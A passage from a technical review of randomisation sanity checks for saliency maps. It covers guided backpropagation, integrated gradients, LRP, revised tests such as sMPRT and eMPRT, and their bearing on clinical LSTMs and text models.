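The study tested gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients (IG) and SmoothGrad, along with three methods designed for image networks. Guided backpropagation modifies the gradient calculation by discarding negative values as they pass back through each rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. GradCAM works at the last convolutional layer and produces a coarse heat map of the regions that raised the score for a class. Guided GradCAM multiplies this heat map by the output of guided backpropagation.

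| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient and SmoothGrad | Map changes substantially | Map changes substantially |
| GradCAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | No change at any stage | Some change, but most of the digit still has positive scores |
| Gradient times input and IG | Outline of the object remains, but signs change | Outline of the object remains, but signs change |

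Guided backpropagation failed the weight test on every network and dataset. On a network that estimates children's bone age from X-rays, its maps with trained and random weights were almost impossible to tell apart.

Guided GradCAM also failed, but that result may be less reliable. In comments published by NIPS (2018), a reviewer noted that the Guided GradCAM maps in the submitted draft looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation maps. Guided GradCAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the GradCAM map, so the result should have been zero wherever the GradCAM map was zero, but in some places it was not.

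IG and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of Inception v3. SSIM, HOG and the Spearman correlation of absolute values all showed that the maps still resembled the originals. But the Spearman correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The methods still marked the same pixels as important, but whether a pixel counted for or against the prediction had become arbitrary. After the label test, Adebayo and colleagues warned that an analyst could mistake maps from a network trained on shuffled labels for legitimate explanations.

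This matters for cohort rankings because many of them discard the signs, which changed under randomisation in these tests. A ranking by mean absolute IG uses only the magnitudes, which survived it.

The plain gradient did best of the methods most often used on recurrent networks, although its result was not a clear pass. In an earlier version of the work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), four of the same researchers reported that the rank correlation for gradients fell at first but then stayed steady as they randomised the middle of Inception v3. They concluded that random and trained networks give similar explanations. The later paper, which replaced this one and responded to criticism from two of the creators of IG, describes the gradient as sensitive to the weights. Neither paper sets a threshold for how much a map must change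 to pass.

The result for GradCAM also depends on the measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM was among the highest of any method, close to that of guided backpropagation, which failed. This may be because GradCAM maps are smooth and coarse, and two smooth maps can have a high SSIM even when they highlight different regions.

### Why the input shows through

A linear model shows why gradients and IG behave differently in these tests. For $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the gradient is *w*, so random weights give a random map. IG gives

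$$\mathrm{IG}(x) = (x - x') \odot w,$$

where *x*′ is the baseline. Random weights change *w* but not the difference between the input and the baseline. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021) gives this multiplier, which does not depend on the model's parameters, as the reason IG fails the tests on images. Gradient times input has the same weakness.

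Adebayo and colleagues mistakenly print the IG formula for a linear model with *w*/2 in place of *w*. They integrate *w*α along the path from baseline to input, but the gradient of a linear model is *w* at every point on the path. For *f*(*x*) = 3*x*, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises by 6, so IG should attribute 6 to *x*, but the printed formula gives 3. The error does not affect their conclusions, because halving every score leaves the rankings and correlations the same.

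The same thing can happen with a patient record. The invented example below compares a trained linear model with a random one. The readings are in standard deviations above average, so multiplying each reading by its weight gives both gradient times input and integrated gradients with an average patient as the baseline.

| Feature | Reading | Trained weight | Random weight | Trained product | Random product |
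|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 4.0 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 2.00 | −1.60 |
| Breathing rate | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Heart rate | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Creatinine | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Temperature | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

The two models' weights have a Spearman correlation of 0 when ranked by absolute size, so the gradient passes the test. The products, ranked the same way, have a correlation of 1 because the features are in the same order in both models, from lactate to temperature. This correlation drops to 0 when signs are included. A doctor who saw only the order would find nothing wrong with the random model, even though high lactate lowers its predicted risk.

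The products fail in this example because the readings differ in size much more than the weights do. If all five readings were about equally far from average, the weights would determine the order and the products would pass too. Photographs of digits are an extreme case. Most of their pixels are black and have a value of zero, so the product for those pixels is zero whatever the weights are.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested the effect on ImageNet photographs. They multiplied a photograph by two unrelated sets of random numbers, as if these were gradients, and the two products still resembled each other. A conference reviewer argued that the underlying problem is the special role these methods give to zero. Zero can mean "no ink" in a picture of a digit, but in a photograph it means black, which still carries information. The special role of zero also makes these methods favour unusual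 readings in a standardised patient record.

### Edges from a random filter

The input can show through even in a plain gradient if the network is convolutional. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU at each position and a final sum:

$$l(x) = \sum_{i,j} \max\big(0, (w * x)_{ij}\big).$$

Here $w * x$ is the result of sliding the filter *w* over the image *x*. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active ReLUs, so it depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are active. In a uniform part of the image, they are all active or all inactive, and every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, only some are active, so the gradient is different.

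A single row of pixels with brightness values 1, 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5 shows the effect. An arbitrary filter with weights −0.5, 0.9 and −0.6, centred on the second to fifth pixels, gives −0.2, −2.6, 1.0 and −1.0. Only the output at the fourth pixel is positive, so only its ReLU passes a gradient, and the gradients for the six pixels are 0, 0, −0.5, 0.9, −0.6 and 0. The saliency map marks the boundary between dark and bright, although the filter's weights were not learned.

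Edge detectors mark sharp changes in brightness in an image without using a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues compared edge detector output with several saliency maps and found a striking resemblance, strongest for guided backpropagation and its variants. An object's edges often coincide with what a viewer expects the network to use, so the viewer may accept an edge map as an explanation.

A map that resembles the output of an edge detector can still be faithful. As one reviewer pointed out, a one-layer convolutional network is a kind of edge detector, so a faithful explanation of it should show edges. The edge-detector argument also depends on filters that compare neighbouring pixels. A standard LSTM has no such filters, so the argument doesn't explain how one with random weights could produce a sensible-looking map.

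### Why guided backpropagation reproduces the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that guided backpropagation can recover the input from a random network. Their network has one convolutional layer with *N* filters, a ReLU and an output layer, and all its weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. For a single image patch *y*, the map is proportional to

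$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(V_i)\, w_i \,\mathbf{1}[\,w_i \cdot y > 0\,],$$

where $w_i$ is a filter and $V_i$ is its weight in the output layer. The last factor is 1 if the filter responds to the patch and 0 otherwise. For the plain gradient, $h(V_i) = V_i$. For guided backpropagation, $h(V_i) = \max(0, V_i)$.

The filters that respond to an image patch *y* all point partly in its direction. Their components in other directions are equally likely to be positive or negative, so these cancel and the average filter points along *y*. Guided backpropagation multiplies each filter by a non-negative number, so the sum also points along *y*. Together, the sums for all the patches approximately restore the original image, whichever class the analyst chose to explain. The plain gradient multiplies the filters by positive and negative numbers that average zero, which leaves only noise.

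The approximation improves with more filters, and small patches need fewer. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand 3 × 3 colour filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1. In their experiments, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable picture of a cat from a random CNN with 256 larger filters, while the plain gradient produced noise. Both methods produced noise from a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller version of the picture, a fully connected network produced a worse image than a CNN with 64 filters.

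Training only partly changes this. Trained filters ignore some patches, such as those without edges, so guided backpropagation recovers a filtered version of the image, which looks like a cleaner explanation but still reveals little about the network's decision. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that a trained network classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

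Several related methods also fail the weight test. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested eight methods that replace the gradient with a modified backward rule, and found that only DeepLIFT depended properly on the later layers. Some of the others pass back only positive contributions, which amounts to multiplying by a series of matrices with no negative entries. Such products tend to converge to a matrix that maps every starting vector to the same direction.

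For example, suppose each layer multiplies by

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

After three layers, an explanation that starts as (1, 0) becomes (0.504, 0.496), and one for the opposite prediction, which starts as (0, 1), becomes (0.496, 0.504). Sixt and colleagues saw this convergence in practice with one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which gave nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in a photograph of both animals. Gradients avoid it because their matrices include negative entries.

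Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, explain these failures together by showing that guided backpropagation, LRP and two similar methods all discard negative terms in a way that makes the result align more with the input. Nie and colleagues' proof requires normally distributed weights, but theirs, for a random network with one hidden layer, requires only that the weights have mean zero and no preferred direction. Newer methods can have the same problem. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that one of its proposed methods, a variant of LRP, had a Spearman correlation of about 1.00 after the researchers randomised the last three layers of an image network.

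Guided backpropagation, the method that failed most clearly in 2018, differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs. The standard LSTM and GRU use sigmoid and tanh instead, so in these networks it is identical to the plain gradient unless ReLU layers are added. The mixed results for IG and gradient times input are more relevant to recurrent clinical models, because clinical studies use both methods on them.

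### Ruling methods out

Adebayo and colleagues claim only that a method that fails the tests is unsuitable for debugging a model, finding outliers in its training data or explaining the relationship the model learned between inputs and outputs. They present the work as a step towards stricter evaluation, not a final judgement on existing methods.

A method that fails the randomised-weights test may still reveal something about the network's architecture, which stays the same when the weights are random. Architecture alone can be useful. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that a random CNN with only its final layer trained can reach 4% accuracy on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, where guessing would give 0.1%. The textbook therefore requires only that the map depend strongly on the model, and rejects the stricter requirement that an untrained network's map contain no information.

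A method can pass both tests and still be uninformative, so Sarpong and Commey call them necessary but not sufficient. One of the conference reviewers had made the same point before publication, writing that the tests could identify bad explanations but not really good ones. The weight test has since become a standard metric, listed as such in *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations. Its results need careful interpretation, though, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that they depend on the task, and *Shortcomings of Top Down Randomization Based Sanity Checks* (2023) showed that maps of random noise score well on the test.

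## What passing or failing a randomisation test shows

A randomisation test measures the similarity of two attribution maps, one from a trained network and one from a randomised network. High similarity suggests that the attribution method ignores what the network learned, and low similarity suggests that it doesn't. Both inferences can be wrong. The maps can be similar because they share many zeros or because the task limits how much they can differ, and they can be dissimilar because both are mostly noise.

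### Shared zeros

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note About* to the first version of the tests, which had produced a Spearman correlation of nearly 1 between integrated gradients (IG) maps from trained and randomised networks on MNIST digits. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and with a black baseline IG gives them all a score of zero, whatever the network. Taking absolute values put these pixels in a tie for last place in both maps, and the ties counted as agreement in the Spearman correlation.

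A short calculation shows how large the effect is. Suppose two large maps of non-negative scores share a fraction *p* of zeros and are otherwise independent. Let the ranks run from 0 to 1. The zeros all have the average rank *p*/2, and the other scores spread evenly from *p* to 1, with an average of (1 + *p*)/2. These averages differ by 1/2, so the covariance between the two sets of ranks is *p*(1 − *p*)/4. The variance of each set is the same amount plus the spread among the nonzero scores, (1 − *p*)³/12. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

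$$\rho = \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}.$$

| Share of zeros | Spearman correlation of unrelated maps |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 |

Patient records have many zeros too. Of the 76 hourly inputs in Harutyunyan and colleagues' grid, 17 are masks and 59 hold the variables' values. If the category columns stay as 0s and 1s, each of the 17 variables can have only one nonzero value in any hour, so at least 42 of the 76 inputs (55%) are zero. For IG with an all-zero baseline, the formula gives a correlation of at least 0.89 between two unrelated networks. If staff measured only five of the variables in a typical hour, 12 of the masks would also be zero, and the correlation would be 0.96.

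Cells that match the baseline can inflate the correlation, so it is better to compare only the cells that differ from it. In a record that is half zeros, an overall correlation of 0.90 corresponds to only 0.30 among the other cells. When Sundararajan and Taly compared only the cells that differed from the baseline in 50 MNIST images, the correlation dropped sharply as soon as they randomised the output layer, then levelled off at around 0.4.

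The correlation did not fall to zero because IG multiplies by the input even when the weights are random. Each score is then in effect the input times a random number, so two such maps both tend to have large scores where the input is large. The researchers simulated this and found an average correlation of 0.424 (99% interval 0.413 to 0.437). Further randomisation should not bring the correlation for unsigned IG on these images below that average.

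The floor depends on how much the inputs vary in size. The log of a score's size is the log of the input's size plus the log of the random number's size, so the correlation between two random networks' log scores equals the share of their variance that comes from the inputs. If a patient's standardised readings and the random numbers all follow a normal distribution, that share is one half. A few extreme readings would raise it.

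When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs of the scores, the correlation over the whole image fell to 0.0. Zeros then rank between the positive and negative scores, so they no longer create agreement if the random signs are balanced. This is a good defence of signed IG scores, but not of cohort rankings by mean absolute IG. Sundararajan and Taly also say they have not shown that attribution methods are trustworthy.

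Plain gradients need not be zero where the input is zero, but in a recurrent network vanishing saliency can cause a related problem. Suppose it makes every gradient in the first 24 hours of a 48-hour record smaller than every gradient in the last 24, in both the trained network and the random one. The two maps then have a Spearman correlation of 0.75 even if they are otherwise unrelated, because both rank the later half of the record above the earlier half.

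An analyst can measure the floor by comparing random networks with each other. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of neural networks that model the Earth system, does this with five random models as a control. If the maps of a trained and a random network are no more alike than those of two random networks, the remaining similarity comes from the input and the architecture. The study also used Pearson correlation instead of Spearman, because its maps contain many values near zero, and found that IG did fairly well. Pearson correlation reduces the problem these values cause but doesn't remove it for unsigned scores. If two maps share zeros in 80% of positions and their other scores are drawn independently from an exponential distribution, their Pearson correlation is 0.44.

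Without such a control, an intermediate score is hard to interpret. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) reports that a steering network's maps had a rank correlation with the originals of 0.44 partway through the cascade and 0.56 once every layer was random. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to the geometry of the input and concludes that the maps depend substantially on the trained weights. That may be right, but 0.56 could be the floor for these images or well above it. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues in which different methods' explanations of the same prediction had a median rank correlation below 0.5. One method's maps for a trained network and a random one can therefore be about as similar as two methods' maps for the same network.

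### Measures that disagree

Even after allowing for the floor, whether a method passes can depend on the measure used. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho compared several methods' maps before and after randomising the last three layers of VGG16, an image classifier. SplitLRP is the LRP variant mentioned earlier, and DeepLIFT compares activations with those for a reference input.

| Method | HOG | Spearman | SSIM |
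|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP (four versions) | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45–0.56 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| IG | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Gradient | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

SplitLRP looks more sensitive to the weights than DeepLIFT when measured by SSIM, but the order reverses under Spearman correlation, where SplitLRP hardly responds and DeepLIFT responds strongly. IG and the plain gradient also reverse order, though part of the reason may be that Captum, the software library the researchers used, takes the gradient's absolute value by default.

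A method can have a Spearman correlation of 1.00 and an SSIM of 0.5 because Spearman correlation depends only on order. If randomisation changed the scores for creatinine, heart rate and lactate from 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0, the contrast would change greatly but the ranking would stay the same. SplitLRP therefore fails the test when it is used to rank features. Zimmermann and Loho attribute the result to the method repeatedly multiplying non-negative weights, so that changes in the last layers have almost no effect.

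Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two maps treated as long vectors, can produce the opposite error by making an explanation appear to fail even though it changed. Two unrelated maps have a cosine of 0.96 if all their scores are positive and vary by only about 20% around the average. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.963 for its built-in explanation of a medical image classifier after full randomisation, but the rank correlation was negative, and the top 10% of image patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Similarly, *Playing the network backward* found a HOG correlation of about 0.86 for LIME and KernelSHAP despite low Spearman correlations. The HOG correlation was high because both methods divided the image into the same regions before scoring them.

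The measure should therefore match the ranking a study reports. If a study reports a top-*k* count, overlap between the two top-*k* lists is more relevant than Spearman correlation, because reordering the features at the bottom wouldn't change the count.

### Tasks on which the maps should agree

A method may fail a randomisation test even when its map for the trained network is correct, because its map for a random network may highlight the same features. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for the trained network highlights the digit, and so will the map for a random network that responds to any non-blank pixels. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld argue that guided backpropagation may have failed the test for this reason.

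They describe the problem with a causal graph. The task determines both the images and what the trained network learns, and the image and the network together determine the saliency map. To find the effect of training on the map for an image *x*, they average over the tasks *t* that the image could belong to:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x;M_t) - S(x;M')\big)\Pr(T=t \mid X=x).$$

Here $S(x;M_t)$ is the map from a network trained on task *t*, and $S(x;M')$ is the map from a random network. The original test used only ordinary tasks, such as identifying digits.

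Yona and Greenfeld's argument shows that the effect of training on a saliency map can differ from one task to another, so a failure on one task doesn't establish that a method ignores the network in general. They call the task a confounder, which is not quite right. The test compares the trained and randomised networks on the same image, and holding the image fixed already blocks the path in their graph that would cause confounding.

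They then built tasks on which a trained network should attend to only part of the image:

- **Half digits.** They deleted the bottom half of a random half of the MNIST images and trained a network to detect the deletion.
- **Digits with shapes.** They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, both with 99% accuracy.
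- **Pairs of photographs.** They placed a photograph from one group of five classes, such as espresso, beside one from a second group, such as baboon. The network had to name the class from the first group and was right about 77% of the time.

On all three tasks, guided backpropagation gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks. For the espresso and baboon pair, the random network's map covered both photographs, while the trained network's covered only the espresso. Plain gradients did equally well, so these tests gave no reason to prefer one method to the other.

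The evidence is limited to example images, without similarity scores, and the researchers randomised only the weights and did not shuffle the labels. The evidence is compatible with Nie and colleagues' proof that guided backpropagation can recover the input from a random network. A random network passes on everything in the image, but a trained network may have learned to ignore the baboon, and guided backpropagation can show this.

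However, a hospital can't choose its task to suit the method. If a method gives the same ranking for trained and random mortality models, it doesn't help the hospital that the method would respond to training on some other task. The task argument therefore weakens the general verdicts from 2018 but makes it more important to test a method on the data in question. Results can also change with the type of data. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* found that saliency maps responded more to randomised weights on text than on images.

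### Why noise scores best

A method does well on a randomisation test if its feature rankings differ between the trained and random networks, so random noise can do well too. If a method gave every feature a new random number each time it ran, the Spearman correlation between its rankings for the two networks would be about zero, which is normally the best possible result.

In *Shortcomings of Top Down Randomization Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues proved a version of this for SSIM. For matching patches *A* and *B* of two maps, SSIM multiplies a term that compares the patches' means, which is never larger than 1, by

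$$\frac{\varepsilon + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)},$$

where ε is a small constant. If the means are fixed and the covariance can't be negative, the smallest value occurs when the covariance is zero, as it is for unrelated noise. That minimum is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)}.$$

For maps scaled from 0 to 1, ε is usually 0.0009. If each patch has a standard deviation of 0.2, the bound is about 0.01, compared with a score of 1 for identical maps. If negative covariances are possible, noise may no longer score lowest, but its score is still close to zero. The researchers proved similar results for Spearman correlation and for the average squared difference between normalised maps.

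Noise in a method's scores can hide a serious fault in a randomisation test. Suppose that 90% of the variance in the scores is noise that changes whenever the weights change, and the other 10% is a pattern copied from the input. The correlation between the trained and random maps would be 0.1, which looks like a clear pass even though the only stable part of the map does not depend on the network.

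Binder and colleagues suspect that plain gradients benefit from this, because gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so erratically from one input to the next that they resemble noise. Two unrelated maps with an average of zero would score 2 on the squared-difference measure, and gradients and IG scored close to 2. But a faithful method might also produce unrelated maps for a trained and a random network, so a score near 2 can't distinguish a noisy method from a faithful one.

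The evidence for noisy gradients comes from deep image networks and may not apply to LSTMs, which use smooth sigmoid and tanh functions instead of ReLUs. An analyst can check whether an LSTM's gradients are also erratic by altering a patient's readings very slightly and recomputing the ranking. If the ranking changes each time, it would pass the randomisation test because it is unstable, whether or not it reflects what the model learned.

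### What survives randomisation

A faithful map should sometimes stay partly the same when an analyst randomises only the upper layers, because the lower layers keep what they learned. If those lower layers ignore an input, the layers above can't respond to it. For example, if an LSTM's hidden state doesn't depend on temperature, the predicted risk won't either, whether the output layer is trained or random. A faithful method gives temperature a score of zero in both cases. A method that gave it a nonzero score after randomisation would do better on the test but would be wrong.

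Binder and colleagues randomised every layer of VGG16 above layer 12 and computed LRP maps with five sets of random weights. Areas such as grass and the surface of a lake remained unimportant in the maps, while the outline of a fish and the features of a face remained prominent. The maps resembled explanations of the layer 12 activations themselves. Much of the pattern was therefore already present in those activations, before the randomised layers.

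Large activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose that one group of activations is at least *K* times as large as another, and a random layer weights them all by independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. When the large group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the small group's total exceeds it is at most

$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\frac{K}{\sqrt{n_S/n_L}}\right),$$

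where $n_S$ and $n_L$ are the numbers of small and large activations. With *K* = 10 and equal numbers, this is 3.2%. With four times as many small activations, it is 6.3%. Binder and colleagues state the result for ReLU networks, whose activations are never negative, but the calculation uses only the squares of the activations, so it also applies to the hidden state of an LSTM. Units with values near 1 or −1 will usually dominate a random output layer, as they may have dominated the trained one.

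Some networks also contain skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer unchanged. When the team randomised one layer of ResNet-34, which has such connections, the scores for its 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. The explanation also hardly changed, which was correct because the network was still computing much the same function. An LSTM's cell state is a similar direct route, but randomising the recurrent weights also changes the gates that control it.

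These arguments apply mainly to partial randomisation. They don't explain why a map would stay much the same when every layer is random, as the guided backpropagation maps did in 2018. They are still a reason to check how much the predictions have changed at each stage of a cascade before expecting the map to change.

The team also doubted the test because it conflicted with a different kind of evidence. Using three networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they blurred the 30 regions of each photograph that each method ranked highest and measured how far the network's confidence fell. It fell considerably more for regions chosen by guided backpropagation and several LRP variants than for those chosen by plain gradients, gradient times input or IG. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the randomisation test most clearly, was therefore better than those three methods at locating influential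 parts of the image.

Both results can be true because guided backpropagation shows where a network's features respond strongly, and those places often matter to the prediction even if the map shows little about how the network uses them. The blurring test is imperfect, since blurred photographs are unlike anything in the training data, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge. But it is still good evidence that a map that fails a randomisation test can be useful for some purposes.

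### Two repaired tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two new versions of the weight randomisation test. Smooth MPRT (sMPRT, from "model parameter randomisation test") deals with noise. It works as follows:

1. Make 50 copies of the input and add slight random noise to each.
2. Compute a map for each copy with the original network, and average the maps.
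3. Do the same with the randomised network.
4. Compare the two averages with an ordinary similarity measure.

The team also randomised the layers from the bottom up, so that trained lower layers would not keep supplying features to random upper ones.

Averaging made the gradient-based methods look worse by raising their SSIM scores strongly, as the noise theorem predicts. Scores for guided backpropagation and one LRP variant barely changed. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise objection is sound in theory, but in this experiment the noise that averaging removed accounted for only about a tenth of the gap.

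Efficient MPRT (eMPRT) avoids comparing maps cell by cell. It sorts the scores of each map into bins and computes the entropy

$$\xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of scores in bin *i*. Entropy is low when most scores fall in one bin and high when they spread evenly. The result of the test is the relative rise in entropy when all the weights become random, on the assumption that a faithful explanation of a random network will be less orderly. For example, if a trained network's map has six of eight scores in one bin and one in each of two others, its entropy is 0.74. If the random network's map has two scores in each of four bins, its entropy is 1.39, a rise of 88%.

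Ranking the methods by eMPRT gave a very different order from the original test. Guided backpropagation moved above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. No method was consistently best across the four combinations of network and dataset. Random attributions, included as a control, should rank last. They ranked lower than under the original test, but in some cases GradCAM, SmoothGrad or an LRP variant ranked lower still, by small margins.

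Hedström and colleagues compared the tests by measuring whether each gave stable results after minor disturbances to the input or network and different results after major ones. A perfect test would score 1. Across 16 combinations of network, dataset and set of methods, eMPRT scored highest in nine, sMPRT in seven and the original test in none. The improvement was modest, though, with averages of 0.65, 0.62 and 0.61, and many of the differences were within the margin of error.

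eMPRT has a more basic weakness for feature rankings, because entropy depends on how many scores fall in each bin but not on which features have those scores. If the trained network's scores for lactate and temperature are 0.9 and 0.1 and the random network's are 0.1 and 0.9, the ranking has reversed but the entropy is the same, so eMPRT measures no change.

The entropy test's assumption that randomising a network raises the entropy of its gradients may also fail for LSTMs. With random weights and biases near zero, the forget gates are around 0.5, and an input from 10 hours before the end keeps only about a thousandth of its weight along the cell path. In a 48-hour record, almost 80% of the gradients could then fall in a single bin near zero. The entropy might therefore fall after randomisation, and the gradient would score poorly for correctly describing a network that forgets quickly. The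 smooth test with Spearman correlation is a better choice for rankings, but it evaluates an averaged map, and a clinician who sees the ordinary map will also see the noise.

### What a pass and a fail establish

Passing the test shows that the attributions depend on the model's weights, but not that they do so in the right way. If an analyst reversed the sign of every gradient, or moved each feature's score to the next column of the grid, the altered method would still pass whenever the original did. The gradient also passes in cases where it misses the reason for a prediction. For the patient whose lactate had pushed the network's switch fully on, the lactate gradient was almost zero, yet randomising the weights would still change the ranking.

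The local derivative of the hidden state, which Zhang and Shi used for bladder cancer, depends entirely on the LSTM's weights, so it could easily pass a test that randomises the whole model at once. But it leaves out the output layer. Randomising only that layer, the first step of a cascading test, would expose this fault, because the predictions would change while the map stayed identical. Binder and colleagues give reasons why a faithful map may stay partly similar at that step, but those reasons don't explain why a map would stay identical however the output layer uses the hidden state.

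Passing is also common, so it does little to raise confidence in any one method. Hedström and colleagues found that the maps of all ten methods they tested changed to some degree when the weights did.

A fail is more informative, but it doesn't prove that the scores are wrong. In the invented linear model from the previous section, the trained and random versions ranked a patient's five readings in the same order, with lactate first. Yet IG is exactly right for a linear model, and the 2.00 it gave lactate in the trained version is how much that reading raised the patient's score above the average patient's. The fail shows only that the order isn't evidence of what the model learned, because the random version produced it too.

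The same method can fail for single patients and pass for the cohort, so a result for one kind of ranking can't be assumed to hold for the other. In a linear model, a feature's mean absolute IG is the size of its weight times its average distance from the baseline. For standardised readings with a normal distribution, that distance is about 0.8 for every feature, so the cohort ranking follows the weights and will change when they do. For diagnosis codes with a baseline of zero, the average distance is 20 times larger for a code that 40% of patients have than for one that 2% have, so the ranking may mostly reflect how common each code is, even in a random model.

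These cases complicate the view, held by Sarpong and Commey among others, that the tests are necessary but not sufficient. A method must respond to the model on at least some inputs and tasks, but Yona and Greenfeld warn that this condition may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods. A stricter condition, such as a low rank correlation on a particular set of records, does distinguish between them, but a method that is exactly right can fail it. Binder and colleagues therefore accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation affects a method's maps, and reject using it to rank the methods that pass.

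## Randomisation tests on sequence models and medical data

Most of the randomisation tests described so far used photographs or pictures of digits. Patient records are more like text, sensor data or tables: a list of diagnosis codes is a little like a sentence, hourly vital signs are like readings from an industrial sensor, and a set of blood results is like a row in a spreadsheet. Researchers have run versions of the tests on all three kinds of data, as well as on medical images and brain recordings. None of these studies ran both the weight test and the label test on the gradients of a recurrent network trained on patient records, so they offer only indirect evidence about clinical LSTMs.

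### Words and codes

Integrated gradients (IG) did better in randomisation tests on text than on images. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues trained BERT, a transformer language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They randomised its layers from the output down, with ten trials per layer, and compared the IG scores for each word before and after. The median cosine similarity was close to zero, whether or not they multiplied the average gradient by the input's difference from the baseline. On an image classifier, leaving out this multiplication roughly halved the structural similarity (SSIM) between the original and randomised maps. In the label test, training on shuffled labels changed which words IG highlighted, but IG maps of digits kept the digit's shape if they included the multiplication.

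The difference comes from how text models represent words. Each word enters the network as an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and IG scores every number separately. The researchers added these scores to get one score per word, and argue that positive and negative scores cancelled out. A short calculation shows what remains. Suppose that random weights produce gradients $g_d$ that are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. With a baseline of zero, the score for a word with embedding *e* is

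$$\sum_d e_d\, g_d, \qquad \text{which has standard deviation } s\,\lVert e\rVert .$$

Only the length of a word's embedding affects how large its score tends to be. If all words have embeddings of similar length, the input has almost no influence on how the words rank. In an hourly patient grid, each cell holds a single number *x* and its score has standard deviation *s*|*x*|, so unusual readings still tend to score highest.

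By this reasoning, IG should depend more on the model in recurrent networks that embed diagnosis and drug codes than in those that read standardised values from a grid. It could still fail a randomisation test if common codes had larger embedding norms than rare codes.

The evidence from text is limited because Kokhlikyan and colleagues averaged their measures over only ten examples. Similarity scores are also erratic for short sentences. The cosine between two unrelated lists of seven numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.38, so a single value is weak evidence.

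### Sensors and tables

Löffler, Lai and colleagues applied the weight test to data closer to vital signs in *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022). They trained two kinds of convolutional network to classify time series from six public datasets, randomised the networks' weights layer by layer, and used SSIM to compare the maps from nine attribution methods before and after. The maps from plain gradients, IG, LIME and KernelSHAP consistently changed a lot, while those from guided backpropagation, Guided GradCAM and layer-wise relevance propagation often stayed similar. Random maps, which the team included as a control, also did well on the test, as the noise theorem predicts.

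The team left LSTMs out of this test because their saliency had been noisy or had vanished in preliminary trials. In a separate task, the team used a bidirectional LSTM to label each moment of a recording from an electric screwdriver. The LSTM was slightly more accurate than a convolutional network (85% against 83%), but no attribution method reliably placed its high scores in the labelled segments. With saliency this noisy, passing the randomisation test would have been weak evidence that the saliency reflected what the model had learned.

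In another experiment, LSTM attributions stayed stable when the data moved to a different position in the input. Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, placed the same stretch of real data in the first, middle or last third of a longer input and filled the rest with random noise. They then measured how consistently IG ranked the real data across the three positions. Across five datasets, the average Spearman correlation was 0.92 to 0.995 for LSTMs, 0.06 to 0.28 for temporal convolutional networks and 0.03 to 0.45 for transformers. Vanishing saliency does not necessarily lower this correlation, because it can shrink all the scores in an early window without changing their order.

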